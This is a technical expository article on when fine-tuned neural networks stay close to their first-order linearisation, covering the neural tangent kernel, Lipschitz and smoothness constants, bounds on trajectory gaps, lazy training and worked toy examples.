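# When fine-tuned networks stay close to their linearisation: the neural tangent kernel approximation and the conditions that justify it

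## Fine-tuning, the linearised model and the tangent kernel

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network already trained on a large body of data and training it further, usually on a much smaller dataset, so that it does well at one particular task. For example, a developer might take a language model trained to fill in missing words and fine-tune it on a few thousand film reviews so that it sorts them into favourable and unfavourable. A network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, often many millions of them. Training changes these numbers step by step in the direction that lowers a loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights θ0, whereas training from scratch starts from random weights.

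A network's outputs depend non-linearly on its weights, so nobody can write down a formula for the weights that fine-tuning will reach. A common workaround is to replace the network with its best linear approximation near the starting weights θ0. Fine-tuning then becomes a well-understood form of regression.

Some notation is needed to say this exactly. Take n training inputs with one numerical label each, and collect the labels in a vector y. Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x, and f(θ) for the vector of its outputs on all n training inputs. The parameter vector θ, of length p, holds only the weights that fine-tuning is free to change. The squared loss is

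ℒ(θ) = ‖f(θ) − y‖².

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss, summed over the training set and without the factor 1/2 that many other papers include, and adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ0‖² that pulls the weights back towards their starting point. With λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning.

### The first-order expansion

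Let J(θ) be the n × p matrix whose i-th row is the gradient of the i-th output with respect to the parameters, and write J0 for J(θ0). The linearised model is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network around θ0:

g(θ) = f(θ0) + J0(θ − θ0).

On an input x outside the training set, the linearised model gives g(x; θ) = f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0)·(θ − θ0), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters.

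This model is linear in θ but usually not in x. For example, the two-parameter network f(x; a, b) = a sin(bx), with pretrained values a = 1 and b = 2, has the linearisation a sin(2x) + (b − 2) x cos(2x), which is linear in a and b but still oscillates with x. In a real network, the activation functions likewise remain inside f(x; θ0) and the gradient, and only the dependence on the weights becomes linear. *LQF* (Achille, Golatkar and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for fine-tuning a linearised image classifier, describes the linearised model as still highly non-linear in the image. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) notes that deep networks without activation functions are instead linear in their inputs but not in their parameters.

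Put differently, the linearised model is a linear regression in which each input has p features, namely the entries of its gradient at θ0.

### The tangent kernel

A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to each pair of inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the one that matters here, the inner product of the network's parameter gradients on two inputs:

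k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ).

If one small gradient step changes the output on x′, the kernel k(x, x′) determines how much the same step changes the output on x. On the training set, the kernel is the n × n matrix K(θ) = J(θ)J(θ)ᵀ, and K0 is its value at θ0.

Jacot and colleagues showed that, for randomly initialised networks, the kernel is constant during training in the limit of infinite width. At any finite width it changes with the weights, and Lee and colleagues call the kernel of such a network "empirical". Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, stress that the kernel is well defined at any θ0, including one that comes from pretraining. It may still change during fine-tuning.

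### How the outputs move during training

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, with a continuous training time t. For the squared loss with the penalty, the weights of the network follow

θ′(t) = −2J(θ(t))ᵀ(f(θ(t)) − y) − λ(θ(t) − θ0).

Multiplying by J(θ(t)) turns this into an equation for the outputs. Writing K(t) for the kernel matrix at time t, and taking λ = 0 first,

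d/dt f(θ(t)) = −2K(t)(f(θ(t)) − y).

The outputs change in response to the current errors, and the kernel determines how an error on one example affects the outputs on the others. The equation is nonlinear despite its linear form, because K(t) depends on the weights and the weights depend on the whole history of the errors. In general, it therefore has no explicit solution.

Now train the linearised model separately, from the same start, and call its weights w(t). Its gradient matrix is J0 at every moment, so its outputs obey

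d/dt g(w(t)) = −2K0(g(w(t)) − y).

The only change is from K(t) to K0, and it makes the equation solvable: g(w(t)) − y = exp(−2K0t)(f(θ0) − y). On a new input x, if K0 is invertible, the prediction at time t is

g(x; w(t)) = f(x; θ0) + k0(x, X) K0⁻¹ (I − exp(−2K0t)) (y − f(θ0)),

where k0(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs. Lee and colleagues derive the same formula for the loss with the factor 1/2, which removes the 2 in the exponent. As t grows the exponential vanishes, and what remains is kernel regression.

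With a penalty, the extra term in the linearised model's output equation is −λ(g(w(t)) − f(θ0)), and the end point is kernel ridge regression:

g(x; w(∞)) = f(x; θ0) + k0(x, X)(K0 + (λ/2)I)⁻¹(y − f(θ0)).

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, prove this with the full penalty strength in place of λ/2, again because their loss includes a factor of 1/2. Achille and colleagues also write λ, although their loss lacks this factor and differentiating it gives λ/2.

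The regression fits y − f(θ0), the labels minus the pretrained outputs, so a pretrained network that already matches every training label exactly is left unchanged. Some papers omit f(θ0). The kernel regression in Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fits y itself, which discards the pretrained predictions and is correct only if they are zero. *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (Hu, Li and Yu, 2019) also fits the labels directly, but it studies random starting weights, where the initial output can be made zero, for instance by subtracting two identical copies of the network. Doing this to a pretrained network would remove the predictions that make it useful.

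### What the replacement buys

The first benefit of linearising is that the training problem becomes convex. The squared loss is convex in the outputs, but the outputs are not linear in the weights, so the loss as a function of the weights can have many bad stationary points. Replacing f with g makes the loss quadratic in θ, and any positive λ gives it a single minimum. With λ = 0 and more weights than examples, there are many perfect fits, and gradient flow converges to the one nearest θ0. Achille and colleagues point out that, because the minimum has a closed form, one can also calculate how the predictions would change if a given training image had been missing.

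The linearised model can also predict the course of fine-tuning before it is run. Let μ be an eigenvalue of K0 and v its unit eigenvector. The part of the initial error along v contributes (v·(y − f(θ0)))² exp(−4μt) to the loss, so errors along directions with large eigenvalues disappear first. *Predicting Training Time Without Training* (Zancato, Achille and colleagues, 2020) used the linearised dynamics, with an added noise term for random mini-batches, to predict how many steps a ResNet image classifier pretrained on ImageNet would need to reach a given loss. The predictions were within 20% of the true number in 95% of cases and took 30 to 45 times less computation than the actual training. *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning* (Deshpande, Achille and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to choosing among several pretrained models. One of the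 quantities it used is (y − f(θ0))ᵀK0(y − f(θ0)), which is proportional to the initial rate at which the loss falls.

Finally, the existing theory of kernel regression carries over, including its bounds on error for unseen data. For example, Hu and colleagues penalise the distance from the starting weights, replace a very wide network with its linearisation, and bound the error on clean test data for a model trained with some wrong labels. The bound does not depend on the size of the network, but it requires the linearisation to be accurate. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues object that nobody had shown this for training with the penalty.

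### The constants

Five quantities appear in every result about how accurately the linearised model approximates the fine-tuned network. Matrix norms are spectral norms, so the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

| Symbol | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | ‖f(θ0) − y‖ | Initial error of the pretrained network on the training set |
| r | the ball ‖θ − θ0‖ ≤ r | How far from θ0 the next two bounds hold |
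| L | ‖f(θ) − f(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ in the ball | How fast the outputs can change; it also gives ‖J(θ)‖ ≤ L inside the ball |
| β | ‖J(θ) − J(θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖ in the ball | How fast the gradients can change |
| λ | weight on ½‖θ − θ0‖² in the loss | Strength of the pull back to θ0 |

A model with β = 0 equals its linearisation throughout the ball. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues use β for the penalty strength instead, as do Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*.

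### Three different gaps

"Fine-tuning is approximately linear" can mean at least three things, and papers often run them together.

- The same-parameter gap, ‖f(θ(t)) − g(θ(t))‖, compares the network and the linearised model at the same weights, those that the network has reached.
- The trajectory gap, ‖f(θ(t)) − g(w(t))‖, compares the outputs of two models that trained separately from θ0.
- Kernel drift, ‖K(t) − K0‖, is the change in the network's own kernel and does not involve the linearised model's predictions at all.

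A toy case shows how much these measures can differ. Let f(x; θ) = θˣ/x with a single parameter and θ0 = 1, and fine-tune on one example, x = 2 with label 2. The network's output on this example is θ²/2, which starts at 0.5. Gradient flow without a penalty takes θ to 2, where the fit is perfect. The linearised model's output is 0.5 + (θ − 1), which fits the label at θ = 2.5. The trajectory gap on the training set is therefore zero at the end of training, although it peaked at about 0.46 near t = 0.45 because the growing kernel made the network learn faster. The same-parameter gap at θ = 2 is 0.5, and the kernel, here θ², has grown from 1 to 4. On a new input, x = 3, the trained network predicts 2.67 and the trained linearised model 1.83. Agreement on the training set at convergence is weak evidence that the network stayed close to its linearisation, since any two models that fit the same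 labels agree there.

The first two gaps are related by an identity that Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues use in their proof:

f(θ(t)) − g(w(t)) = [f(θ(t)) − g(θ(t))] + J0(θ(t) − w(t)).

The first term is the same-parameter gap before taking norms, and the second is the difference between two predictions of the linear model. In the toy case they are 0.5 and −0.5, so they cancel. In general, a proof has to bound both.

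Predicting a loss curve, as Zancato and colleagues do, requires the trajectory gap to be small on the training inputs. Using kernel regression in place of the fine-tuned network, or applying its generalisation bounds to that network, requires the gap to be small on new inputs too.

The same-parameter gap is the relevant one for anyone reasoning directly about a given change in the weights. For example, *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) defines the "NTK regime" as the setting in which the first-order expansion in the weight change holds, without reference to a second, linear training run.

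Kernel drift matters most for proofs that the network itself will reach zero loss. Without a penalty (λ = 0), the squared error falls at a relative rate of at least 4 times the smallest eigenvalue of K(t), so it is enough that the drift never pushes that eigenvalue close to zero. If the kernel were also constant on both training and new inputs, the trajectory gap would vanish, because the network and the linearised model would have the same output equation. With a penalty, a constant kernel does not guarantee this, because the network's equation contains λJ(θ(t))(θ(t) − θ0), which need not equal λ(f(θ(t)) − f(θ0)).

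Malladi and colleagues define "kernel behavior" by two conditions. Each training step must change the output roughly as predicted by the gradient just before that step, and the gradient must stay close to its value at θ0. With small steps, any smooth network meets the first condition, so the second is the main restriction. It is stronger than requiring the kernel to change little, because gradients can rotate together and leave all their inner products unchanged.

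Achille and colleagues train and deploy the linearised model itself, so they don't need any of the three gaps to be small. The model only has to be about as accurate as a normally fine-tuned network.

### Staying close until training stops

At t = 0 the network and the linearised model have the same outputs, gradients and kernel, with or without a penalty. Their outputs therefore start to move at the same velocity, and the gap between their trajectories at first grows only like t² for any smooth model, including one that ends up far from its linearisation. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) reserves the term "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the two trajectories remain close until the algorithm stops.

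Fine-tuning has to run long enough to remove most of the initial error R0, and by then the weights may have moved far enough to change the gradients. Chizat and colleagues compare the two effects in the ratio κ = βR0/L², which they suggest calling the "inverse relative scale". It is small when the error can disappear before the gradients have changed much. The question is then what must be true of the pretrained network, the task and the penalty for the training paths of the network and its linearisation to stay close until training stops.

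## The Lipschitz and smoothness conditions

The Lipschitz constant L and the smoothness constant β together bound two of the three gaps, the same-parameter gap and the kernel drift. The bounds hold at any weights θ whose distance d = ‖θ − θ0‖ from the pretrained weights is at most r.

### Two inequalities

Write θ_s = θ0 + s(θ − θ0) for the point a fraction s of the way from θ0 to θ. Adding up the changes in output along this straight line gives

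f(θ) − f(θ0) = ∫₀¹ J(θ_s)(θ − θ0) ds.

In the linearised model the gradient matrix is J0 all the way, so the difference between the two models is

f(θ) − g(θ) = ∫₀¹ (J(θ_s) − J0)(θ − θ0) ds.

The point θ_s lies at distance sd from θ0. By the smoothness condition, J(θ_s) − J0 has norm at most βsd, so the integrand has norm at most βsd². Integrating s from 0 to 1 supplies the factor 1/2:

‖f(θ) − g(θ)‖ ≤ (β/2)d².

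L plays no part here. Kernel drift needs both constants. Adding and subtracting J(θ)J0ᵀ gives

K(θ) − K0 = J(θ)(J(θ) − J0)ᵀ + (J(θ) − J0)J0ᵀ.

Each term multiplies a gradient matrix, of norm at most L, by a change in that matrix, of norm at most βd. Hence

‖K(θ) − K0‖ ≤ 2Lβd.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove this as Lemma 1 for any two points in the region, not only for pairs that include θ0. Halving the distance halves the bound on the drift and quarters the bound on the gap, so the kernel can change noticeably while the outputs still follow the linear model closely.

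L need not be a separate assumption, because smoothness already implies ‖J(θ)‖ ≤ ‖J0‖ + βd. Using this bound in place of L gives a drift of at most 2‖J0‖βd + β²d². The norm ‖J0‖ is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of K0 and can be computed before training, so β is the only constant that has to hold over a whole region.

Both proofs use the conditions only on the line segment from θ0 to θ, so the conditions need to hold only in a ball around θ0 that contains θ. Requiring them on the whole parameter space would be too strong, because the layers of a network multiply each other. For example, the product uv of two weights has gradient (v, u), which grows without limit as the weights grow. Even in a ball, L and β can rise with the radius r, and a separate argument has to show that training stays inside.

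*When Muon Meets Task Interference* (2026), a paper on merging fine-tuned models, assumes a locally Lipschitz gradient and a bounded fine-tuning radius, and calls both standard. It argues that a finite step budget, a learning-rate schedule and weight decay keep the radius bounded. They do, but the gradient's Lipschitz constant β within that radius may be large. The paper also derives the Lipschitz assumption from a bounded Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, here of an output with respect to the weights) at θ0, but a bound at θ0 does not limit the Hessian elsewhere within the radius.

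For a single output, β is the largest spectral norm of the output's Hessian over the ball. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) shows that the kernel stays nearly constant in the ball if β is small. For wide, randomly initialised networks with a linear output layer, the paper finds that the Hessian shrinks like one over the square root of the width. It also proves that a model whose kernel is constant over the whole parameter space must be linear in its weights, but this does not hold if the kernel is constant only in a ball. For example, f = √(u² + v²) is curved near u = v = 1, but its gradient has length 1 everywhere there, so its kernel is constant. Measuring little kernel drift therefore does not show that β is small.

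Liu and colleagues also show that the weights must move at least R0/L to fit a label exactly, however many weights there are. At that minimum distance, the bound on the same-parameter gap is (β/2)(R0/L)² = κR0/2, so half the relative scale κ is this bound as a fraction of the initial error.

### A worked example

The model f = uv, with a single training example and pretrained weights u = v = 1, has the linearisation g = u + v − 1. At the same parameters, the two differ by |(u − 1)(v − 1)|. The gradient of f, (v, u), changes by exactly as much as the weights do, so β = 1 everywhere. Gradient flow keeps u = v by symmetry, and without a penalty it stops when u² equals the target.

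| | Target 1.21 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial error R0 | 0.21 | 3 |
| Final weights | u = v = 1.1 | u = v = 2 |
| Distance d | 0.1√2 ≈ 0.14 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Same-parameter gap | 0.01 | 1 |
| Bound (β/2)d² | 0.01 | 1 |
| Kernel u² + v², start to end | 2 to 2.42 | 2 to 8 |
| Kernel drift | 0.42 | 6 |
| Bound 2Lβd | 0.44 | 8 |

The bound on the same-parameter gap is exact in both columns because uv curves most strongly along the line u = v, and training follows that line. If only u had moved, the gap would have been zero at any distance. The drift bound is slightly loose because it replaces ‖J0‖ with L = √2 + d, the largest gradient norm in the ball. The sharper bound, 2‖J0‖βd + β²d², gives the exact drifts, 0.42 and 6.

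With the first target, the gap is about 5% of the change in output that training produced, and the kernel has grown by 21%. With the second, the gap is a third of the change and the kernel has quadrupled. The two cases differ only in how far the label lies from the pretrained output. κ reflects this difference if it uses the gradient at θ0, as Chizat and colleagues define it. It is then 0.105 for the first target and 1.5 for the second. Replacing that gradient with an upper bound L is risky, since a loose L makes κ look smaller than it is.

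### Which networks meet the conditions

The slope of the ReLU activation function, max(z, 0), jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, so no finite β holds in a ball that contains such a jump. For example, if f = max(w, 0) and w moves from 0.1 to −0.9, the network's final output is 0 but the linearised model's is −0.9. The second derivative is zero at both the start and the end, so measuring Hessians at individual points would not reveal this error.

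GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU used in many transformers, is zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, study the family zΦ(sz), which is GELU at s = 1 and approaches ReLU as s grows. Its second derivative at zero is about 0.8s, so every member is smooth, but the smoothness constant grows without bound as s increases. In ordinary training, their ResNet-50 image classifiers reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet with either GELU or ReLU. When they added a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, which brings second derivatives into the weight updates, accuracy rose with GELU and fell with ReLU.

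Kinks matter only if the trainable weights feed into them. Training only a final linear layer gives β = 0, whatever lies below it. But Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also fine-tune OPT-125M, a language model with ReLU feed-forward layers, and train attention weights that sit below those layers, so their smoothness assumption does not strictly hold for that model.

Attention does not have this problem. It computes scores as products of queries and keys, and softmax, a smooth function, turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Because the products behave like uv, the Lipschitz and smoothness constants exist only on bounded sets. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer is Lipschitz in its parameters on any closed and bounded parameter set, with a constant that does not depend on input length. *Uniform Scaling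 Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) shows that gradients with respect to attention parameters are also locally Lipschitz.

Layer normalisation divides a vector of activations by its standard deviation, and is smooth as long as that is not zero. Implementations add a small ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but the function is still steep where the standard deviation is near zero. The one-dimensional version z/√(z² + ε) has slope 1/√ε at zero and a second derivative of up to about 0.86/ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a common default, these are roughly 316 and 86,000. Activations in a working network are usually far from that region, but a bound that covers every case has to include it.

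Theoretical bounds on L and β are typically very large. For example, *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) shows that one attention layer's sensitivity to its parameters is at most 3HA³BN³, where H is the number of heads, N is the length of the token vectors, and A and B limit the size of inputs and parameters. With 12 heads, vectors of length 768 and A = B = 1, this bound is about 16 billion, in norms based on the largest entry. The constants of successive layers then multiply. So the conditions hold for smooth architectures, but it is still unclear whether the constants are small enough for the inequalities to be useful.

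They also depend on the training set. Since f(θ) stacks n outputs, L and β are at most √n times the largest constants for single examples, and R0 is √n times the root-mean-square error. Copying every example four times doubles all three, which leaves κ unchanged. But if the examples' outputs depend on different weights, L grows more slowly than R0 and κ can rise with n. Either way, estimates of L, β and R0 from a small sample of the data do not carry over to the full set.

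### What the published estimates measure

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues describe the Lipschitz assumption as "not limiting", on the grounds that almost every architecture and training method in use limits the network's complexity. Their Appendix K reports measurements for RoBERTa-base, a language model, on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. They drew 100 random sets of weights at each of ten distances from θ0, up to 0.174. For each set they took 1,000 pairs of training inputs and computed the largest value of ‖f(x′; θ) − f(x; θ)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖. The maximum rose from 0.0207 at θ0 to 0.0211 at the largest distance, an increase of less than 2%. A second choice of layers, with radii up to 0.189, gave similar results.

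That ratio is the wrong one for the theorem because it varies the input while holding the weights fixed, whereas L concerns varying weights at a fixed input. The two can be unrelated. For example, the function uv ignores its input, so this procedure would return 0 at every radius, even though the norm of the parameter gradient starts at √2 and the kernel quadruples when the target is 4. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) derives both constants for a transformer block, and their formulas differ.

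Replacing the ratio would not fully fix the test. Training moves the weights in directions to which the outputs are sensitive, and a random direction in the space of some 37,000 trainable weights typically has an overlap of only about 0.005 with any one of those directions. The radii are also short compared with the distances the weights moved in the paper's main CoLA experiments, which ranged from 0.28 to 0.96. The appendix does not address β.

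The same paper gives enough information to estimate ‖J0‖. For the layers in the first test, it reports a regularised condition number of 2,320 for the kernel on 32 examples, with 10⁻⁴ added to each eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalues are close to zero, so the largest is about 0.23 and ‖J0‖, its square root, is about 0.48 on those examples.

β is harder to find. Most published curvature measurements concern the Hessian of the loss, which for the squared loss splits into two parts:

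∇²ℒ = 2JᵀJ + 2 Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇²fᵢ.

The loss Hessian is the sum of two parts. The first, the Gauss–Newton part, is the Hessian the loss would have if the model were linear. Dauphin and colleagues point out that only the second contains information about how the tangent kernel changes, and that it vanishes when the network fits its labels. In the uv example with target 4, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian rises from 6 to 16 during training, while β stays at 1.

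The split is still useful at the start of fine-tuning. The first part then has norm 2‖J0‖² and the second has norm at most 2R0β, so κ bounds the ratio of the second to the first. For uv with target 4, the norms are 4 and 6, and the ratio is exactly κ = 1.5.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) comes closest to measuring this in a fine-tuned language model. It reports curvature within a small subspace of weight changes on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The loss is cross-entropy, so the Gauss–Newton part again has no negative eigenvalues, and any negative curvature must come from the network's own second derivatives. At the start of training, the lowest eigenvalue of the full Hessian was −9.0 × 10⁻⁶, and the Gauss–Newton eigenvalues ran from 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. The second-derivative part must therefore have been at least 0.59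 times as large as the Gauss–Newton part in that subspace, which is far from negligible. By the end of training with the smallest LoRA rank, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 0.05. Smaller errors and flatter outputs would both produce such a fall, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on the other side in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*. They multiplied each part of the loss Hessian by the direction of the loss gradient and compared the lengths of the resulting vectors. In language models, the Gauss–Newton part dominated after the first few steps; in vision transformers, the two parts were comparable for most of training. This suggests that language models may stay closer to linear along the direction of steepest descent, but the networks were trained from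 scratch rather than fine-tuned.

Measurements on larger models give less information about β. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the loss Hessian's spectrum for a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model and found very large negative eigenvalues, again a sign of curved outputs. They also fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter code model and found that ignoring interactions between layers gave an average relative error of 120%. This is a reason for caution about layer-by-layer figures such as those in *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), which computes the top loss eigenvalue separately for each LoRA-adapted matrix in Qwen3.

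Computational difficulty explains part of the gap. According to Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, standard methods can need hundreds of Hessian–vector products, and fast attention code often lacks second derivatives. Their substitute finds the smallest step size that makes the loss rise. It takes five or six forward passes and works at 7 billion parameters, but it too measures the curvature of the loss rather than of the outputs. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) tracks the pretraining loss along the fine-tuning direction, which is relevant to forgetting. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that the norm of the loss Hessian "remains controlled" in fine-tuned vision-language models. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) treats the Hessian of the outputs, but it derives bounds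 for a transformer with specially constructed weights.

None of these works measures β for a fine-tuned transformer. A lower bound would take little computation, since β is at least 2‖f(θ) − g(θ)‖/d² at the fine-tuned weights. Evaluating g takes one Jacobian–vector product per input, a directional derivative that needs no stored copy of J0. *Taylorized Training* (Bai, Krause and colleagues, 2020) used such products to train expansions of up to fourth order for image classifiers starting from random weights. The first-order models ended 30 to 40 points of accuracy below the full networks, and the fourth-order models ended 10 to 13 points below, so the terms that β controls were large in that setting.

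## How the gap grows with training time

The bounds on the same-parameter gap and the kernel drift depend on d, the distance from θ0. To apply them to fine-tuning, we need to know how far the weights move by time t during training without a penalty.

### How far the weights travel

The squared error falls at the rate 4(f − y)ᵀK(t)(f − y). This is never negative, since K = JJᵀ, so the error never rises above R0. As long as the weights stay in the ball where L holds, their speed, 2‖J(θ)ᵀ(f(θ) − y)‖, is at most 2LR0, and

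d(t) ≤ 2LR0t.

A second argument does without the Lipschitz constant. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, and it cannot fall by more than its starting value, R0². The squared speed, integrated over the whole of training, is therefore at most R0², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

d(t) ≤ R0√t.

The linear bound is smaller until t = 1/(4L²), and the square-root bound is smaller after that. At t = 100/L², for example, the linear bound on the distance is 200R0/L and the square-root bound is 10R0/L, while an exact fit requires a distance of at least R0/L.

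### From distance to trajectory gap

Let e(t) = f(θ(t)) − g(w(t)), so that ‖e(t)‖ is the trajectory gap. Subtracting the output equations of the two models gives

e′ = −2(K(t) − K0)(f(θ(t)) − y) − 2K0e.

The first term, kernel drift acting on the remaining error, can drive the two models apart. The second can only pull them together, because K0 has no negative eigenvalues, so dropping it is safe. With the drift bound 2Lβd and the linear distance bound,

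d/dt ‖e‖ ≤ 2‖K(t) − K0‖R0 ≤ 8L²βR0²t, and so ‖e(t)‖ ≤ 4L²βR0²t².

The constant 4 cannot be improved, because in the uv example the gap starts out as 8R0²t², which equals this bound with L² = 2, the squared gradient norm at θ0. For long training, the square-root distance bound is tighter and gives ‖e(t)‖ ≤ (8/3)LβR0²t^(3/2).

These bounds concern the training inputs. For a new input x one also needs the distance between the two sets of weights, and the same method gives

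‖θ(t) − w(t)‖ ≤ 2LβR0²t² + (8/3)L³βR0²t³.

The gap at x is then at most ‖∇f(x; θ0)‖ times this distance, plus (βₓ/2)d², where βₓ is the smoothness constant for the output on x. The bound on new inputs grows faster, as t³ instead of t². Chizat and colleagues use the same split to show that a lazily trained network also generalises like its linearisation.

### The same bound in the lazy training paper

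The t² bound is Theorem 2.3 of Chizat and colleagues in different units. Their squared loss has a factor of 1/2, so their gradient flow runs at half the speed and time t here is time 2t there. They express time as a number of steps, S = 2L²t in the present units (they write K), because gradient descent on their loss with step size 1/L² covers that much time in about S steps. They also multiply the model's outputs by a scale α. At α = 1 the theorem becomes

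‖e‖/R0 ≤ S² · βR0/L² = S²κ,

and substituting S = 2L²t returns 4L²βR0²t². Its side condition, α ≥ S·R0/(rL), becomes 2LR0t ≤ r, which is the linear distance bound again.

Theorem 2.3 bounds the gap between unpenalised fine-tuning and its linearisation. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues leave this comparison to future work, but their bound for penalised training tends to the one in Theorem 2.3 as λ goes to zero.

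### When the bound expires

The linear distance bound guarantees that the weights stay within r of θ0, where L and β hold, until t = r/(2LR0), or for S = rL/R0 steps. If this ball is just large enough to contain an exact fit, with r = R0/L, the guarantee lasts for one step. Extending it to 100 steps requires L and β to hold on a ball with 100 times that radius. The square-root bound guarantees that the weights stay in the ball until t = r²/R0², so 100 steps require only about seven times the minimum radius.

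After that time the weights may still be in the ball, but the theorem no longer applies. A larger r does not always help, because L and β can grow with it. In the uv example with target 4, the largest gradient norm in the ball is L = √2 + r, so the condition 2LR0t ≤ r becomes 6(√2 + r)t ≤ r. No r satisfies it once t reaches 1/6, when 23% of the initial error remains.

### The relative scale κ

Chizat and colleagues arrive at κ by asking what a single small gradient step does. A step of size η lowers the loss by a fraction of about η‖∇ℒ‖²/ℒ. It changes the gradient matrix J by a fraction of at most ηβ‖∇ℒ‖/‖J0‖. Training should be lazy if the loss falls much faster than J changes, so the quantity to look at is the ratio of the second fraction to the first:

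βℒ / (‖J0‖·‖∇ℒ‖) ≈ βR0/(2‖J0‖²) = κ/2.

The approximation replaces ‖∇ℒ‖ = 2‖J0ᵀ(f(θ0) − y)‖ with 2‖J0‖R0. The factor 1/2 in the ratio does not matter for an order-of-magnitude test, and Chizat and colleagues drop it.

In the uv example, a step with η = 0.01 lowers the loss by about 8% for either target, but it changes the gradient by 0.42% for target 1.21 (κ = 0.105) and by 6% for target 4 (κ = 1.5).

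Both training runs have exact solutions. For a label y, the network's output is y/(1 + (y − 1)e^(−4yt)) and the linearised model's is y − (y − 1)e^(−4t). The table compares the largest gap between these outputs with the bounds at the time when that gap occurs, using the smallest ball that each distance bound allows.

| | Target 1.21 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.105 | 1.5 |
| Largest trajectory gap | 0.0068, at t ≈ 0.37 | 0.92, at t ≈ 0.215 |
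| As a share of R0 | 3.3% | 31% |
| t² bound at that time | 0.068 | none, since t > 1/6 |
| t^(3/2) bound at that time | 0.041 | 6.7 |

κ separates the two cases correctly. The bounds are far less precise. For target 1.21 they are 6 to 10 times too large, and for target 4 the only one still available exceeds 2R0 = 6. No gap can be larger than 2R0, since both models' errors are at most R0.

A large κ does not rule out lazy training, as Chizat and colleagues note. κ depends on the largest curvature in any direction, and training may never move in that direction. For example, suppose f = a + cb², with one training example and b = 0 at the start. The gradient with respect to b is 2cb = 0, so b never moves, and the network and its linearisation follow identical paths. Yet β = 2c, so κ = 2cR0 can be arbitrarily large.

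A small κ guarantees a small gap only for a limited number of steps, because the theorem bounds the gap by S²κ. Suppose the uv model with target 4 has a third weight a and a second training example, on which its output is 100a and already correct. The largest gradient norm is now 100, and κ drops from 1.5 to 0.0003. The uv part of the problem is unchanged, so the gap still peaks at 0.92, or 31% of R0. Reaching that peak now takes about 4,300 steps, because the large gradient along a forces the steps to be small, but the bound stops being informative after about 80 steps.

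Chizat and colleagues argue that the S² bound is still informative for large or ill-conditioned problems, where training usually stops well before convergence. But fine-tuning often takes thousands of steps, and even for S = 1,000 the bound guarantees a gap below 10% of R0 only if κ is below 10⁻⁷.

### Why a good pretrained model helps

The gap bound is proportional to R0². If pretraining halves the initial error R0 without changing L or β, the bound at any given time falls to a quarter, and its ratio to the initial error halves. The time for which the weights provably stay in the ball doubles under the linear distance bound and quadruples under the square-root bound.

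The scale α in the lazy training theorems has the same effect. Suppose the initial output is zero. Chizat and colleagues' objective for the squared loss, ‖αf − y‖²/α², equals ‖f − y/α‖². Training a model with its outputs scaled up by 10 is therefore the same as training the original model on labels a tenth as large and then multiplying its outputs by 10. A pretrained network whose predictions need only small corrections is in this position without any artificial scaling.

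*Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) finds the same connection in an earlier convergence guarantee for deep linear networks, whose output is a product of weight matrices. The guarantee requires the distance between the initial product and the target matrix to be less than the target's smallest singular value. The paper notes that this condition makes κ small, so the guarantee covers lazy training.

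A low initial error does not guarantee a small κ, because κ also depends on the size of the gradients. With pretrained weights u = v = s, the uv model has κ = R0/(2s²). For an initial error of R0 = 3, κ is 1.5 at s = 1, 0.015 at s = 10 and 150 at s = 0.1.

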